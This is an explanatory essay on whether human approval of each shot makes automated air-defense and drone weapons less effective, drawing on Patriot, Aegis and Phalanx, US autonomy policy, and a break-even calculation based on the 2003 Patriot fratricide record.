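# Does Human Authorization Make Automated Weapons Less Effective? The Evidence

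## What it means for a person to authorize an automated weapon

In an automated weapon, a computer does some or all of the work of finding a target, aiming and firing. Armies and navies have relied on these weapons for air defense since the 1980s, because an incoming missile can leave a crew only seconds to respond. Similar software now helps steer some attack drones. Human authorization, or approval, is a person's decision that such a weapon may fire. A person can authorize a single shot or, in advance, firing on a whole class of targets.

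Governments are now deciding how much human approval to require, and much of the debate assumes that approval always makes a weapon less effective, so one that must wait for a person will lose to one that need not. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the US command responsible for defending North America, told a Senate committee in February 2020 that people should move toward supervising machines so that forces could operate "at the speed of relevance". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), written by an Army lawyer, traces how official views shifted after that. In 2021 a Pentagon official working on defenses against small drones told reporters that the military had no authority to take people out of the decision. By 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, doubted that a person could still take part in every decision. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna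 Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, looks further ahead. It argues that operators will not keep up with the data or the pace of a war between unmanned systems, so the military should pull them back to remote stations and eventually into a supervising role.

If human authorization always makes automated weapons less effective, every approval requirement reduces fighting strength for the sake of law or ethics. But authorization may improve the performance of some weapons, or performance against some targets, and removing the requirement in those cases would make the weapons less effective.

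U.S. policy on autonomous weapons is changing quickly. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on these weapons (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer (Oliverio, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Earlier in the year, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI developer Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

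### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one decision to fire at one target, together with the shots that follow. Suppose an unknown object is flying toward an air base guarded by a battery of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defense missile.

The battery's radar detects the object by sending out signals and picking up the echo. People have already chosen which area the radar searches and have little else to do at this point. Computers then combine successive echoes, often from several sensors, into one record of the object's position, speed and heading. Crews call this record a track, and every later step depends on it. Tracks can be wrong. Electromagnetic interference once gave Patriot a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the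 system for more than 35 years.

The next step is to identify what the object is and whose it is. The computer classifies the track from sensor measurements. It can also use Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange that lets an aircraft show it is friendly. A missing reply does not prove an aircraft is hostile, since its equipment may be broken or switched off. In Hawley's outline of the Patriot decision cycle, humans apply outside information and context at this stage, before anyone considers firing. They may have information the machine lacks, for instance that a friendly patrol is due back along that route.

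The person who then decides to fire may be some way from the radar screen, because a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries and an Air Force authority gives them permission to engage. After the decision, computers work out the intercept point and the launcher fires. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight, whereas a gun crew can't recall a round once it has been fired.

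Finally, the crew assesses the result. If the target is still flying, a person or the system must decide whether to shoot again, with less time than before.

A person can therefore take part in almost every step, but planners usually use "approval" to refer to only one of them. An operator who has no part in the firing decision may still have prevented a mistake by correcting an identification a minute earlier. An operator can also make the final decision to fire with only the machine's own classification to go on.

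### The forms of control

The simplest way to tell the forms apart is by what happens if the person does nothing.

| Form of control | What the person does | If the person does nothing during the attack | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-shot approval | Approves each engagement | The weapon holds its fire | Semi-automatic mode; "human in the loop" |
| Veto control | Watches, and can stop an engagement | The weapon fires | Automatic mode with override; supervisory control; "human on the loop" |
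| Advance approval | Sets rules beforehand for which targets the weapon may engage, where and when | The weapon fires at targets that fit the rules and at no others | Doctrine statements, in the US Navy |
| Full autonomy | Activates the weapon | The weapon fires, and nobody can intervene | "Human out of the loop" |

Patriot can operate in either of the first two ways with the same radar, missiles and crew. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. A crew that is confused, distracted or slow will therefore tend to let an attacker through in semi-automatic mode, and to let the system fire at whatever the computer has chosen in automatic mode.

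When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley writes that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system designed for the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where a computer can more easily misidentify objects. The guidance changed for ballistic missiles because, in Hawley's judgment, those engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part. So the appropriate form of control can depend on the target, even for the same weapon.

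Veto control also varies in how much control it gives. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it is close to all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. The crew nominally supervises the machine, but in practice they can do little more than stop a shot if they notice in time.

Per-shot approval has a similar weakness, because an operator may approve every recommendation without checking any of them. This can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. DiNapoli objects to the phrase "human in the loop" partly because it sets no threshold for how much the human must contribute. He also argues that whether someone is in the loop depends on which process is being considered. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving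 the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In military cases, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop, whereas others would call that order a form of control.

The word "autonomous" has no settled meaning either. Hawley reserves it for systems in which humans cannot intervene at all, and calls a highly automatic weapon with an override "near-autonomous". Under the broader US policy definition, quoted by CSIS, a weapon is autonomous if it can pick and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" once it is switched on. Patriot in automatic mode meets this definition even though its crew can stop it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in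 the Pentagon's current push. The CSIS paper adds that the definition should also cover the software that assigns targets to drones. That seems right for approval too, because a person who approves a strike from a list may be leaving the larger choice to the software that compiled the list.

### Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

Most of the combat evidence comes from three American systems. They differ mainly in range, which largely determines how much time a person has to authorize firing.

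Patriot protects bases, cities and other sites on land against aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and shorter-range (tactical) ballistic missiles. It entered service in January 1984, and the Army began adding a limited defense against ballistic missiles in 1988. Its interceptors can reach aircraft up to roughly 100 miles away, but ballistic missiles only at much shorter distances. A separate system, THAAD, defends against longer-range ballistic missiles.

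Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, links each ship's radars, computers and weapons to defend against air, surface, underwater and ballistic missile threats. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), a Navy account, describes how its computers merge data from many sensors into one track file and calculate when and where to intercept, while operators select the weapon. The sequence can take seconds. Officers can also load rules in advance under which the ship fires automatically.

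Phalanx is the last line of defense on many of the same ships. It is a 20 mm Gatling gun with its own radar that shoots at anti-ship missiles and aircraft, and it is useful only within about a mile. According to *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), the Navy wanted a response faster than human reaction and designed Phalanx to work without the ship's other systems. A land version defends against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

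### What counts as effective

Air defenses need speed to stop attackers. If a defender fires too late or not at all, the threat gets through, and sailors call it a leaker. If approval takes five seconds and the crew had thirty to spare, the delay has not made the defense less effective.

An effective defense also avoids false engagements, which means firing at something that is not a threat, such as a friendly aircraft, an airliner or a track that does not exist. A false engagement that hits one's own or allied forces is called fratricide, or friendly fire. Patriot batteries killed friendly aircrew this way in 2003. Requiring approval tends to increase missed threats and reduce false engagements, because waiting for a person gives an attacker more time but also gives the crew a chance to notice that the target is an ally. A comparison that counts only the delay will always favor the weapon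 that does not wait.

Crews also need to conserve ammunition, because a launcher holds few interceptors and one fired at a false track is not available for the next attack. Large attacks can put severe pressure on stocks. By the CSIS count, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, alongside 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. A defender who fires a scarce missile at every object on the screen will soon have none left for the most serious threats.

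To be effective, a weapon must also remain in use after an accident. After Patriot shot down a British jet in 2003, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone returned them to ready. Allies can impose limits too. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter about the policy rewrite that a friendly-fire incident could lead to the loss of basing or overflight rights. He thought this gave adversaries a reason to provoke one by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. A test that measured only the time from detection to launch would not measure these losses.

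### What US policy requires

The governing document is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in November 2012 and replaced the text in January 2023. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Those who authorize or operate the weapons must do so with care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The department explained when it released the text that a weapon must also have been shown to perform reliably under realistic conditions.

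The rule concerns what a weapon's design allows and does not require anyone to approve each shot. The word "appropriate" leaves the amount of judgment open. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing paper for members of Congress, cites a 2018 government white paper that called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no one level suits every case. Per-shot approval, veto control and advance approval can all satisfy the rule. Senior officials review certain weapons under the directive, but the department has disclosed little about how it applies those reviews or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore have few rulings to help them work out what "appropriate" means.

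Allied standards are about as loose. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website.

The directive may already have changed. Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update and called for a review every year. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Gallego questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops.

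In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define it. According to Liang, covered weapons would have to allow supervision by human operators, include a way to stop an engagement or end it early, and keep records of how they selected targets. That wording would permit veto control. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually add to the thin evidence on false engagements. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons behave as expected against an adapting enemy, while the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

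## Three answers: approval loses fights, approval wins them, or it depends on the crew

People on every side of this debate agree that operators sometimes click "approve" without looking, and almost nobody defends it, but they disagree about what to do. Some would take the person out of the firing decision. Others would guarantee the person enough time to think, and a few doubt that either change matters much until the crew understands its weapon.

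### Approval costs effectiveness

The first argument against human approval is that it takes too long. As a commander in Afghanistan, General John Murray made life-and-death decisions around a map with his staff, and the lawyer always got a say. In 2021, when he led Army Futures Command, the Army's modernization headquarters, he told a conference on the law of future war that future commanders would not have "30 seconds to stand around a mapboard", according to the news site Breaking Defense.

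The year before, an expert on an Army panel applied the point to single shots. He worked on a program in which the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had soldiers command swarms of simulated robots, which the soldiers kept interrupting. According to Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*, which could not name him under the event's rules, he said that for each approval the machine sends an image of the target, a person looks at it, and the machine waits for the person to press the button. He called that "an eternity at machine speed" and warned, "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose."

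A duel between two otherwise equal armed drones illustrates the argument that approval loses fights. They detect each other at the same moment, one fires while the other waits for human approval, and the one that waits loses. This result depends on the drones detecting each other at about the same time and on the faster one identifying its target correctly. A drone that detects its enemy ten seconds earlier can wait for approval and still fire first.

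*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, makes the point more generally. AI can cut the time for observing and interpreting almost to nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed while a person makes the decision. This becomes a "structural disadvantage" against an enemy who skips the review. The article limits this claim to a narrow class of decisions, and its figures come from computer security, where the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack exploiting it fell from a year around 2021 to a day in 2026. The article has no comparable figures for missiles or guns.

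The US military's AI strategy also emphasizes speed, but it means how quickly the department adopts AI. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, issued it on January 9 as a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. "Speed wins", Hegseth wrote, and the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy. The memorandum sets no rule about who approves a shot, but it could affect approval indirectly. One project will develop AI agents for managing battles, up to and including "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to hitting it. An office that must report its deployment speed every month has a reason to treat a human check as a delay.

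A large attack raises a different problem, because even a quick operator cannot approve hundreds of shots. Murray asked his audience whether a person facing a hundred or more low-flying drones that were jamming American sensors could choose which to hit first and then make "100 individual engagement decisions." He also doubted that anyone needed to, since the drones carry no people and the land version of Phalanx already fires at rockets and mortar rounds without a person approving each shot. But he said a person must take part in any decision to kill another human.

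Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, used similar cases in March 2026 to explain his dispute with Anthropic. In one, which he described to Pirate Wires, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep, and an AI-guided laser shoots them down. In the other, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. That is enough time to press a button, but Michael argued that the approval would add nothing because the operator might be unable to make out the target by eye. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions for both cases; the company disputes parts of his account.

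Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, took the numbers argument further in 2024. They argue that decisions pile up faster than people can make them, and each late decision makes the next one more out of date. Operators then improvise. They bundle many recommendations into one approval, accept whatever the machine proposes, or change the system's settings without permission, while their superiors still believe that a person is in control. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. The user spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt like nothing more than "a stamp of approval". They conclude, with regret, that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable.

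The last argument is that a drone that needs permission to fire cannot fire if it loses contact with the person who must approve the shot. The Army panelists noted that a person needs at least one clear picture of the target, and often video, to make an informed decision. Sending these requires a strong, steady connection while the enemy jams signals, hacks the network and bombs any transmitter it can find.

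These arguments are all against requiring approval for each shot, and they apply much less to approval given in advance. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, a July 2026 essay in Small Wars Journal, proposes advance approval. It was written by Eric Wesley, a retired lieutenant general who was Murray's deputy, and Aaron Poynton, a defense technology executive, in response to a House bill that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" when AI-enabled weapons kill intentionally. In their example, a commander sends out an autonomous system for one hour, in a set area, against enemy armored vehicles. The commander has already set its rules of engagement, how confident it must be before it fires, and how to abort. They ask whether a tired person clicking "approve" in the last second would add any judgment. The bill already exempts defenses against incoming weapons. Wesley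 and Poynton argue that this exemption concedes the principle, so the only remaining question is which other missions qualify.

### What 80% and 98.8% leave out

Wesley and Poynton cite two accuracy figures from Murray's 2021 talk. In the Cold War, tank gunners trained on flash cards of NATO and Warsaw Pact vehicles, and the Army judged a young soldier ready for battle at 80% correct. Murray said algorithms on experimental platforms could reach about 98.8%. Wesley and Poynton ask why human action itself should be the safety standard if a machine is right 99 times in 100.

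The 80% was a pass mark, the lowest score the Army would accept, so it doesn't show how well gunners performed. Murray may also have misremembered it. A post in *Future soldier technology (modified thread)*, an online forum discussion, quotes him as telling NPR in July 2021 that the mark was 90%. A soldier scoring 80% would make about 17 times as many errors as the algorithm, and one scoring 90% would make about eight times as many.

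Recognition tests are also easier than combat. They measure whether a system can identify the type of vehicle in a picture, but a gunner needs to know whose vehicle it is and whether it makes sense to shoot it now. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so a system that identified every vehicle type correctly could still mistake one side's tanks for the other's. Test pictures also don't usually show an enemy who is trying to fool the camera.

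The scores also leave out how many of the objects in view are enemies. Suppose an algorithm that is right 98.8% of the time, on friends and enemies alike, looks at 1,000 vehicles of which 10 are hostile. It would flag nearly all 10, but also 1.2% of the other 990, or about 12. More than half of the vehicles it flagged would not be hostile.

If a person who is right only 80% of the time checks those 22 vehicles, and their mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, about 2 of the 12 false targets and about 8 of the 10 real ones get through. So a checker who is much less accurate than the machine can still prevent most of its false engagements, but will miss about two real enemies. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each mistake does. The benefit vanishes if the person simply accepts the machine's label. Murray was describing the two working together, since he added that the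 algorithm "just makes a recommendation" and the soldier pulls the trigger. Comparing the soldier alone with the algorithm alone doesn't test that arrangement.

### Approval adds effectiveness

Supporters of approval argue that people have knowledge the machine lacks and make different mistakes. Their argument does not require people to be right every time. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) starts his case for human judgment from a 27-hour firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009, and he acknowledges in the title that soldiers misidentify people too.

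In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, a former Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, described a 1983 case in which human judgment caught a false alarm. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was watching a warning system when it reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to pass the report up, which would almost certainly have led to retaliation. Petrov held it back because he reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was relying on his knowledge of how a nuclear war would begin, which no sensor had measured. However, one case does not establish how often operators catch such errors, or how often they would doubt a real attack.

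Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, made the most detailed recent case in an April 2026 paper. Its argument rests on a difference between old and new software. Patriot and Aegis follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace after a failure. Machine-learning systems work out their own rules from examples, and when conditions differ from those examples they can be wrong without any sign of doubt, a weakness engineers call brittleness. ARI's example is Maven, the Pentagon's system for spotting objects in imagery. It was first trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine when Russia invaded, until its developers added satellite pictures of Ukraine.

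An enemy can also cause such failures on purpose. Researchers have stuck tape on a stop sign in a pattern that made an image-recognition system classify it as a speed limit sign. A person looking at the sign would still see a stop sign, but someone who sees only the system's label and confidence score has no independent way to notice the trick.

ARI also argues that approval can be quick. It quotes Scharre's view that a person could often stay in the loop "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay". The operator would only authorize the target, and the weapon would steer itself as homing missiles do today.

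Human approval may also keep a weapon in use. After Patriot's second friendly-fire shootdown in 2003, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defense, which in Hawley's view took them out of the fight. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it argued that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. But the Patriot batteries had people at the controls in 2003 and lost their commanders' trust anyway, so having a person present secures that trust only if the person prevents mistakes.

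ARI proposes a law requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the shot. ARI policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik defends the number in the group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, citing studies of drivers taking back control from self-driving cars. The studies found that people grasp almost nothing of a situation in under three seconds, and that their understanding improves up to about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. For an upper limit, she cites research on identifying friends and enemies in combat, in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification markedly worse.

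This evidence is fairly thin. A driver watching a road has a different task from an operator watching a radar track, as Viteznik partly acknowledges when she says there is little research on weapons. The combat studies measured the harm from out-of-date positions, which has little to do with how long a person needs to think. Five seconds is plausible as the minimum time to notice something wrong, but much less plausible as enough time to check whose aircraft is on the screen.

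The proposal would let commanders waive the delay when a mission required it, if they notified Congress, and would exempt time-critical defenses. Viteznik's examples of exempt systems are guns that shoot down mortar rounds and devices on armored vehicles that destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds. Most of the cases that officers raise against approval, such as Michael's hypersonic missile, would therefore fall outside the rule.

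However, the exemption relies on a person or computer to identify the target as an incoming weapon, and that identification can be wrong. In both 2003 Patriot shootdowns, which ARI uses as its main warnings, the computer classified the target as a missile, so an exemption for shots at missiles would probably have covered both shootdowns.

The main objection to the proposal is that it gives the enemy an advantage in speed. If China or Russia fielded weapons that fire at machine speed, an American drone or tank that had to pause for five seconds would lose the duel described above. Viteznik concedes that the floor "will be a disadvantage" in that case. She answers that American systems already have delays from slow data links, and that commanders could use the waiver. But if commanders used the waiver throughout a major war, the rule would remain in force mainly where speed matters least.

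The Cipher Brief article raises a sharper objection, that a delay slows the weapon and prevents no mistakes if the operator approves everything anyway. The Lavender user had 20 seconds per target, four times ARI's minimum, and still only rubber-stamped the machine's choices. ARI accepts that time alone is not enough, and that operators also need training, displays that explain the machine's reasoning, and commanders who expect them to question it.

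### It depends on the crew

For Hawley, those other conditions matter most. He concluded from his work on Patriot that an automated system with an undertrained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If the crew cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one, the computer is deciding even in semi-automatic mode.

He places most current weapons in what researchers call the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. The software can run unaided nearly all the time, but it still needs a person at a few critical moments, which is when people perform worst. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defense school, described the work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and then a minute of panic. Operators' attention fades when nothing happens for hours, so they are slow to notice when something does, and they have to work out what is happening before they can intervene sensibly.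 Their manual skills have also decayed because the machine does the work.

Some engineers design systems in ways that make this worse. Igor Cherepinsky, who led work on automated helicopters at Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense in 2017 that when designers don't know how to make a machine do something, they hand control back to the human, even if the human has no chance of success. In the same article, Scharre said that an inattentive operator provides only "the illusion of human judgment".

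Part of Hawley's explanation is how armies manage people. He argues that more automation requires more expertise, because a supervisor must understand the machine well enough to know when it is wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead put less experienced soldiers on Patriot crews and trained them less. Much of the training was rote drills, which Hawley says made the crews brittle like the software, able to handle familiar cases and little else. He wants crews to practice on hard, ambiguous cases and learn from experience when to trust the system. He also wants designers to test weapons with real operators while they can still change the design.

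Hawley does not always favor more human control. He says that large numbers of ballistic missiles arriving together would overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot, and he counts too much distrust of a machine as an error, along with too much trust. He also writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, and that it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision at all. These doubts weaken the most hopeful reading of his work, in which better crews make approval worth having. They also strengthen the case for removing approval, but only if the machine is reliable enough to run alone, and Hawley argued in 2017 that the machines were not.

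Kahn (2025) extends Hawley's argument from air defense to AI in general. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a device, is the purpose of the technology because it frees people for harder choices, but it is dangerous because people also hand over judgments they should have kept. Sometimes people should leave the task to the machine. Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and manual corrections make crashes more likely. Kahn is more hopeful than Hawley about training. She thinks armed forces could become unusually good at managing offloading, because they control how their people train, test equipment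 and follow procedures far more than a company controls its customers.

In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano, then writing for the National Defense University, describe how the problem grows. Users question a system less when it performs quickly and consistently, and over time they can give its reasoning as much weight as independent human analysis, or more. They recommend continuous checks against real conditions but admit that these use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save, which tempts commanders to skip them. They did not measure how quickly operators stop questioning a system, so their account remains a hypothesis about new AI tools, although Hawley saw much the same thing happen to Patriot crews.

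If Hawley is right, comparing semi-automatic and automatic mode alone cannot settle whether approval helps, because the same approval step might prevent a shootdown in one battery and only add delay in another.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as Murray's view that only a person should decide to kill a person, but much of it is about five quantities that combat records and experiments can at least partly measure.

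| Quantity | Approval costs effectiveness | Approval adds effectiveness | It depends on the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available: the seconds between a usable track and the last useful moment to fire | Too short, and an enemy who does not wait fires first | Long enough for a brief check, except against incoming weapons | Useful only to a crew that already understands the situation |
| Errors caught: the machine's false engagements that a person stops | Few, because busy operators accept what the machine proposes | Many, especially with unfamiliar or deceptive targets | Close to none with an undertrained crew |
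| Errors added: real threats that a person lets through, and false engagements that a person causes | Many, because people tire, misidentify targets and improvise | Fewer than the errors they catch | More when skills decay or the crew misunderstands its settings |
| Links: how often a request for approval gets through | Too rarely under jamming | Often enough in many missions, and a weapon out of contact is also one that nobody can recall | Less important for a crew in contact with its weapon |
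| Numbers: how many targets arrive for each person who must approve | Hundreds, which nobody can handle one by one | Manageable outside the exempt defenses | Too many in a mass missile attack, where Hawley also favors automation |

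## When approval pays for itself: a break-even calculation

A short calculation compares the machine's errors with the operator's. It shows how many real threats a defender can miss through late or mistaken decisions before approval does more harm than good.

### The rule

The calculation compares per-shot approval with full automation, in which the weapon fires at every track the computer selects. It needs six numbers.

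| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Share of the selected tracks that are real threats |
| c | Share of the false targets that a person stops |
| m | Share of the real threats lost because approval came late or a person wrongly refused it |
| k | Chance that an engagement destroys a real threat |
| L | Loss from a missed threat |
| F | Loss from a false engagement |

Under full automation, the system fires a fraction 1 − p of its shots at false targets, and each of these causes a loss of F. It fires the rest at real threats. The interceptor fails to stop a real threat with probability 1 − k, and each failure causes a loss of L. The average loss per track is therefore (1 − p) × F + p × (1 − k) × L.

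Adding a person changes this in two ways. The person stops a share c of the false engagements, which saves (1 − p) × c × F. The person also causes the defense to lose a share m of the real threats. Some of those would have got through anyway, because the interceptor would have missed, so the extra loss is only p × m × k × L. Every other loss is the same with or without the person. Approval therefore beats full automation when

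**(1 − p) × c × F > p × m × k × L**

In words, the false engagements that a person prevents must cost more than the extra threats that get through.

Engineers have long used this approach. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected losses to decide whether a person or a machine should handle a failure. They compared the two as alternatives, whereas a weapon that needs approval uses both in sequence.

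The rule assumes that a person can only stop shots, but a person can also order a mistaken one, as the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes did when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Each such mistake adds a loss of F, which counts against approval.

### The 2003 Patriot totals

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew (Hawley 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). So p is 9/11, or about 82%.

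Suppose that a missed missile is as bad as a mistaken shootdown (F = L), that a person would have stopped one of the two false engagements (c = 0.5), and that interceptors always work (k = 1). Approval then does more good than harm if it causes the system to miss fewer than 1 in 9 real threats (m < 1/9). At the break-even point, it would have saved one aircraft and let one of the nine missiles through.

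If a missed missile is ten times as bad as a shootdown, the limit falls to about 1 in 90. The campaign had only nine missiles, so approval would have been worthwhile only if it caused none of them to be missed.

Treating the interceptors as perfect is a reasonable approximation here. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts advising the Pentagon, counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Setting k at 8/9 only moves the limit from 1 in 9 to 1 in 8.

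### What moves the answer

| Change to the 2003 example | Share of real threats that approval can lose |
|---|---|
| None (F = L, c = 0.5, k = 1) | 1 in 9 |
| A person stops 90% of false targets | 1 in 5 |
| A person stops 10% of false targets | 1 in 45 |
| A missed missile costs ten times as much as a shootdown | 1 in 90 |
| Ten times as many missiles, with the same two false targets | 1 in 90 |

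The ratio of friendly to hostile tracks largely determines p. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, and the Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. About one sortie in 20,000 ended in a false engagement, but there were so few enemy missiles that these errors made up 18% of all engagements.

With that many aircraft and only one missile, the computer would have selected two false targets for each real one. Approval would then have been worthwhile unless it caused every real threat to be missed. A mass missile attack would favor firing without approval, and the board noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit one. But the board expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would make it more harmful both to fire at a false target and to miss a real one.

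A shortage of time mainly lowers c under veto control, but raises m under per-shot approval. Patriot operators, for example, had about 15 seconds to veto a shot in automatic mode. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan judged that too short to sort out false targets on the radar or settle doubts about whether an aircraft was friendly.

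Operators also do worse when they have more tracks to check, so a defender can ask for approval on only some of them. If a person stops fire on half of the false targets and loses 10% of the real ones, with F = L and k = 1, approval is worthwhile for any track with less than an 83% chance of being a real threat, and the weapon should fire at the others without asking.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) tested a more general version of this idea on a simulated radar screen. Participants had limited time to label moving objects as hostile or not. One experiment measured how accuracy changed with the number of objects. In another, the computer sent participants the objects for which a human check would reduce the expected loss most, which worked better than choosing objects without looking at the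 data on each one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for checking financial documents, in which the confidence level at which a check is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would cost.

Selective checking works only if the computer can accurately estimate when it is likely to be wrong. If it classifies a friendly jet as a missile with high confidence, it will not send that decision to a human for approval.

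### Why a second look at the same screen adds little

Signal detection theory helps explain when a person's check is worth having. A detector gives each object a score for how much it resembles a threat. Because of noise, some friendly aircraft score higher than some missiles. The detector's sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the average scores of threats and harmless objects, measured in standard deviations. Its threshold is the score above which it raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed threats, and doesn't change the sensitivity.

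*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applies the theory to a person who checks an automatic alarm. It models the person and the alarm as "partially correlated noisy channels", meaning that some of the same noise affects both. A friendly jet comes up for approval only because something, such as a bad speed reading or a failed IFF reply, made the computer classify it as a threat. An operator who sees only the machine's display sees the result of the same error.

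In the extreme case, the screen shows only the label "missile". Every selected track looks the same, so the operator can only refuse some of them at random, and c equals m. The rule then reduces to (1 − p) × F > p × k × L, which is also the condition for the battery to do better by never firing. On the 2003 totals, a shootdown would have to be more than 4.5 times as bad as a missed missile for this condition to hold.

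A screen that also shows the computer's score helps a little more, because the operator can refuse doubtful tracks. But engineers could get the same result without delay by raising the computer's threshold.

Approval therefore helps most when the person has outside information, which Patriot crews often lacked in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with a weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters. Under those conditions, a person may stop fewer than the assumed half of false targets.

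Even independent information may add less than one would expect. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) calculates the best sensitivity (d′) a person could reach with help from an alarm if the two had unrelated information and the person weighed it perfectly. A person and an alarm that each have a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together. If threats and harmless objects are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, that raises accuracy from 69% to 74%. When the alarm's d′ is 2 and the person's is 1, the pair reaches only about 2.06, which raises accuracy from 84% for the alarm alone to 85%. A person who trusts the alarm too little can make the pair worse than the alarm alone.

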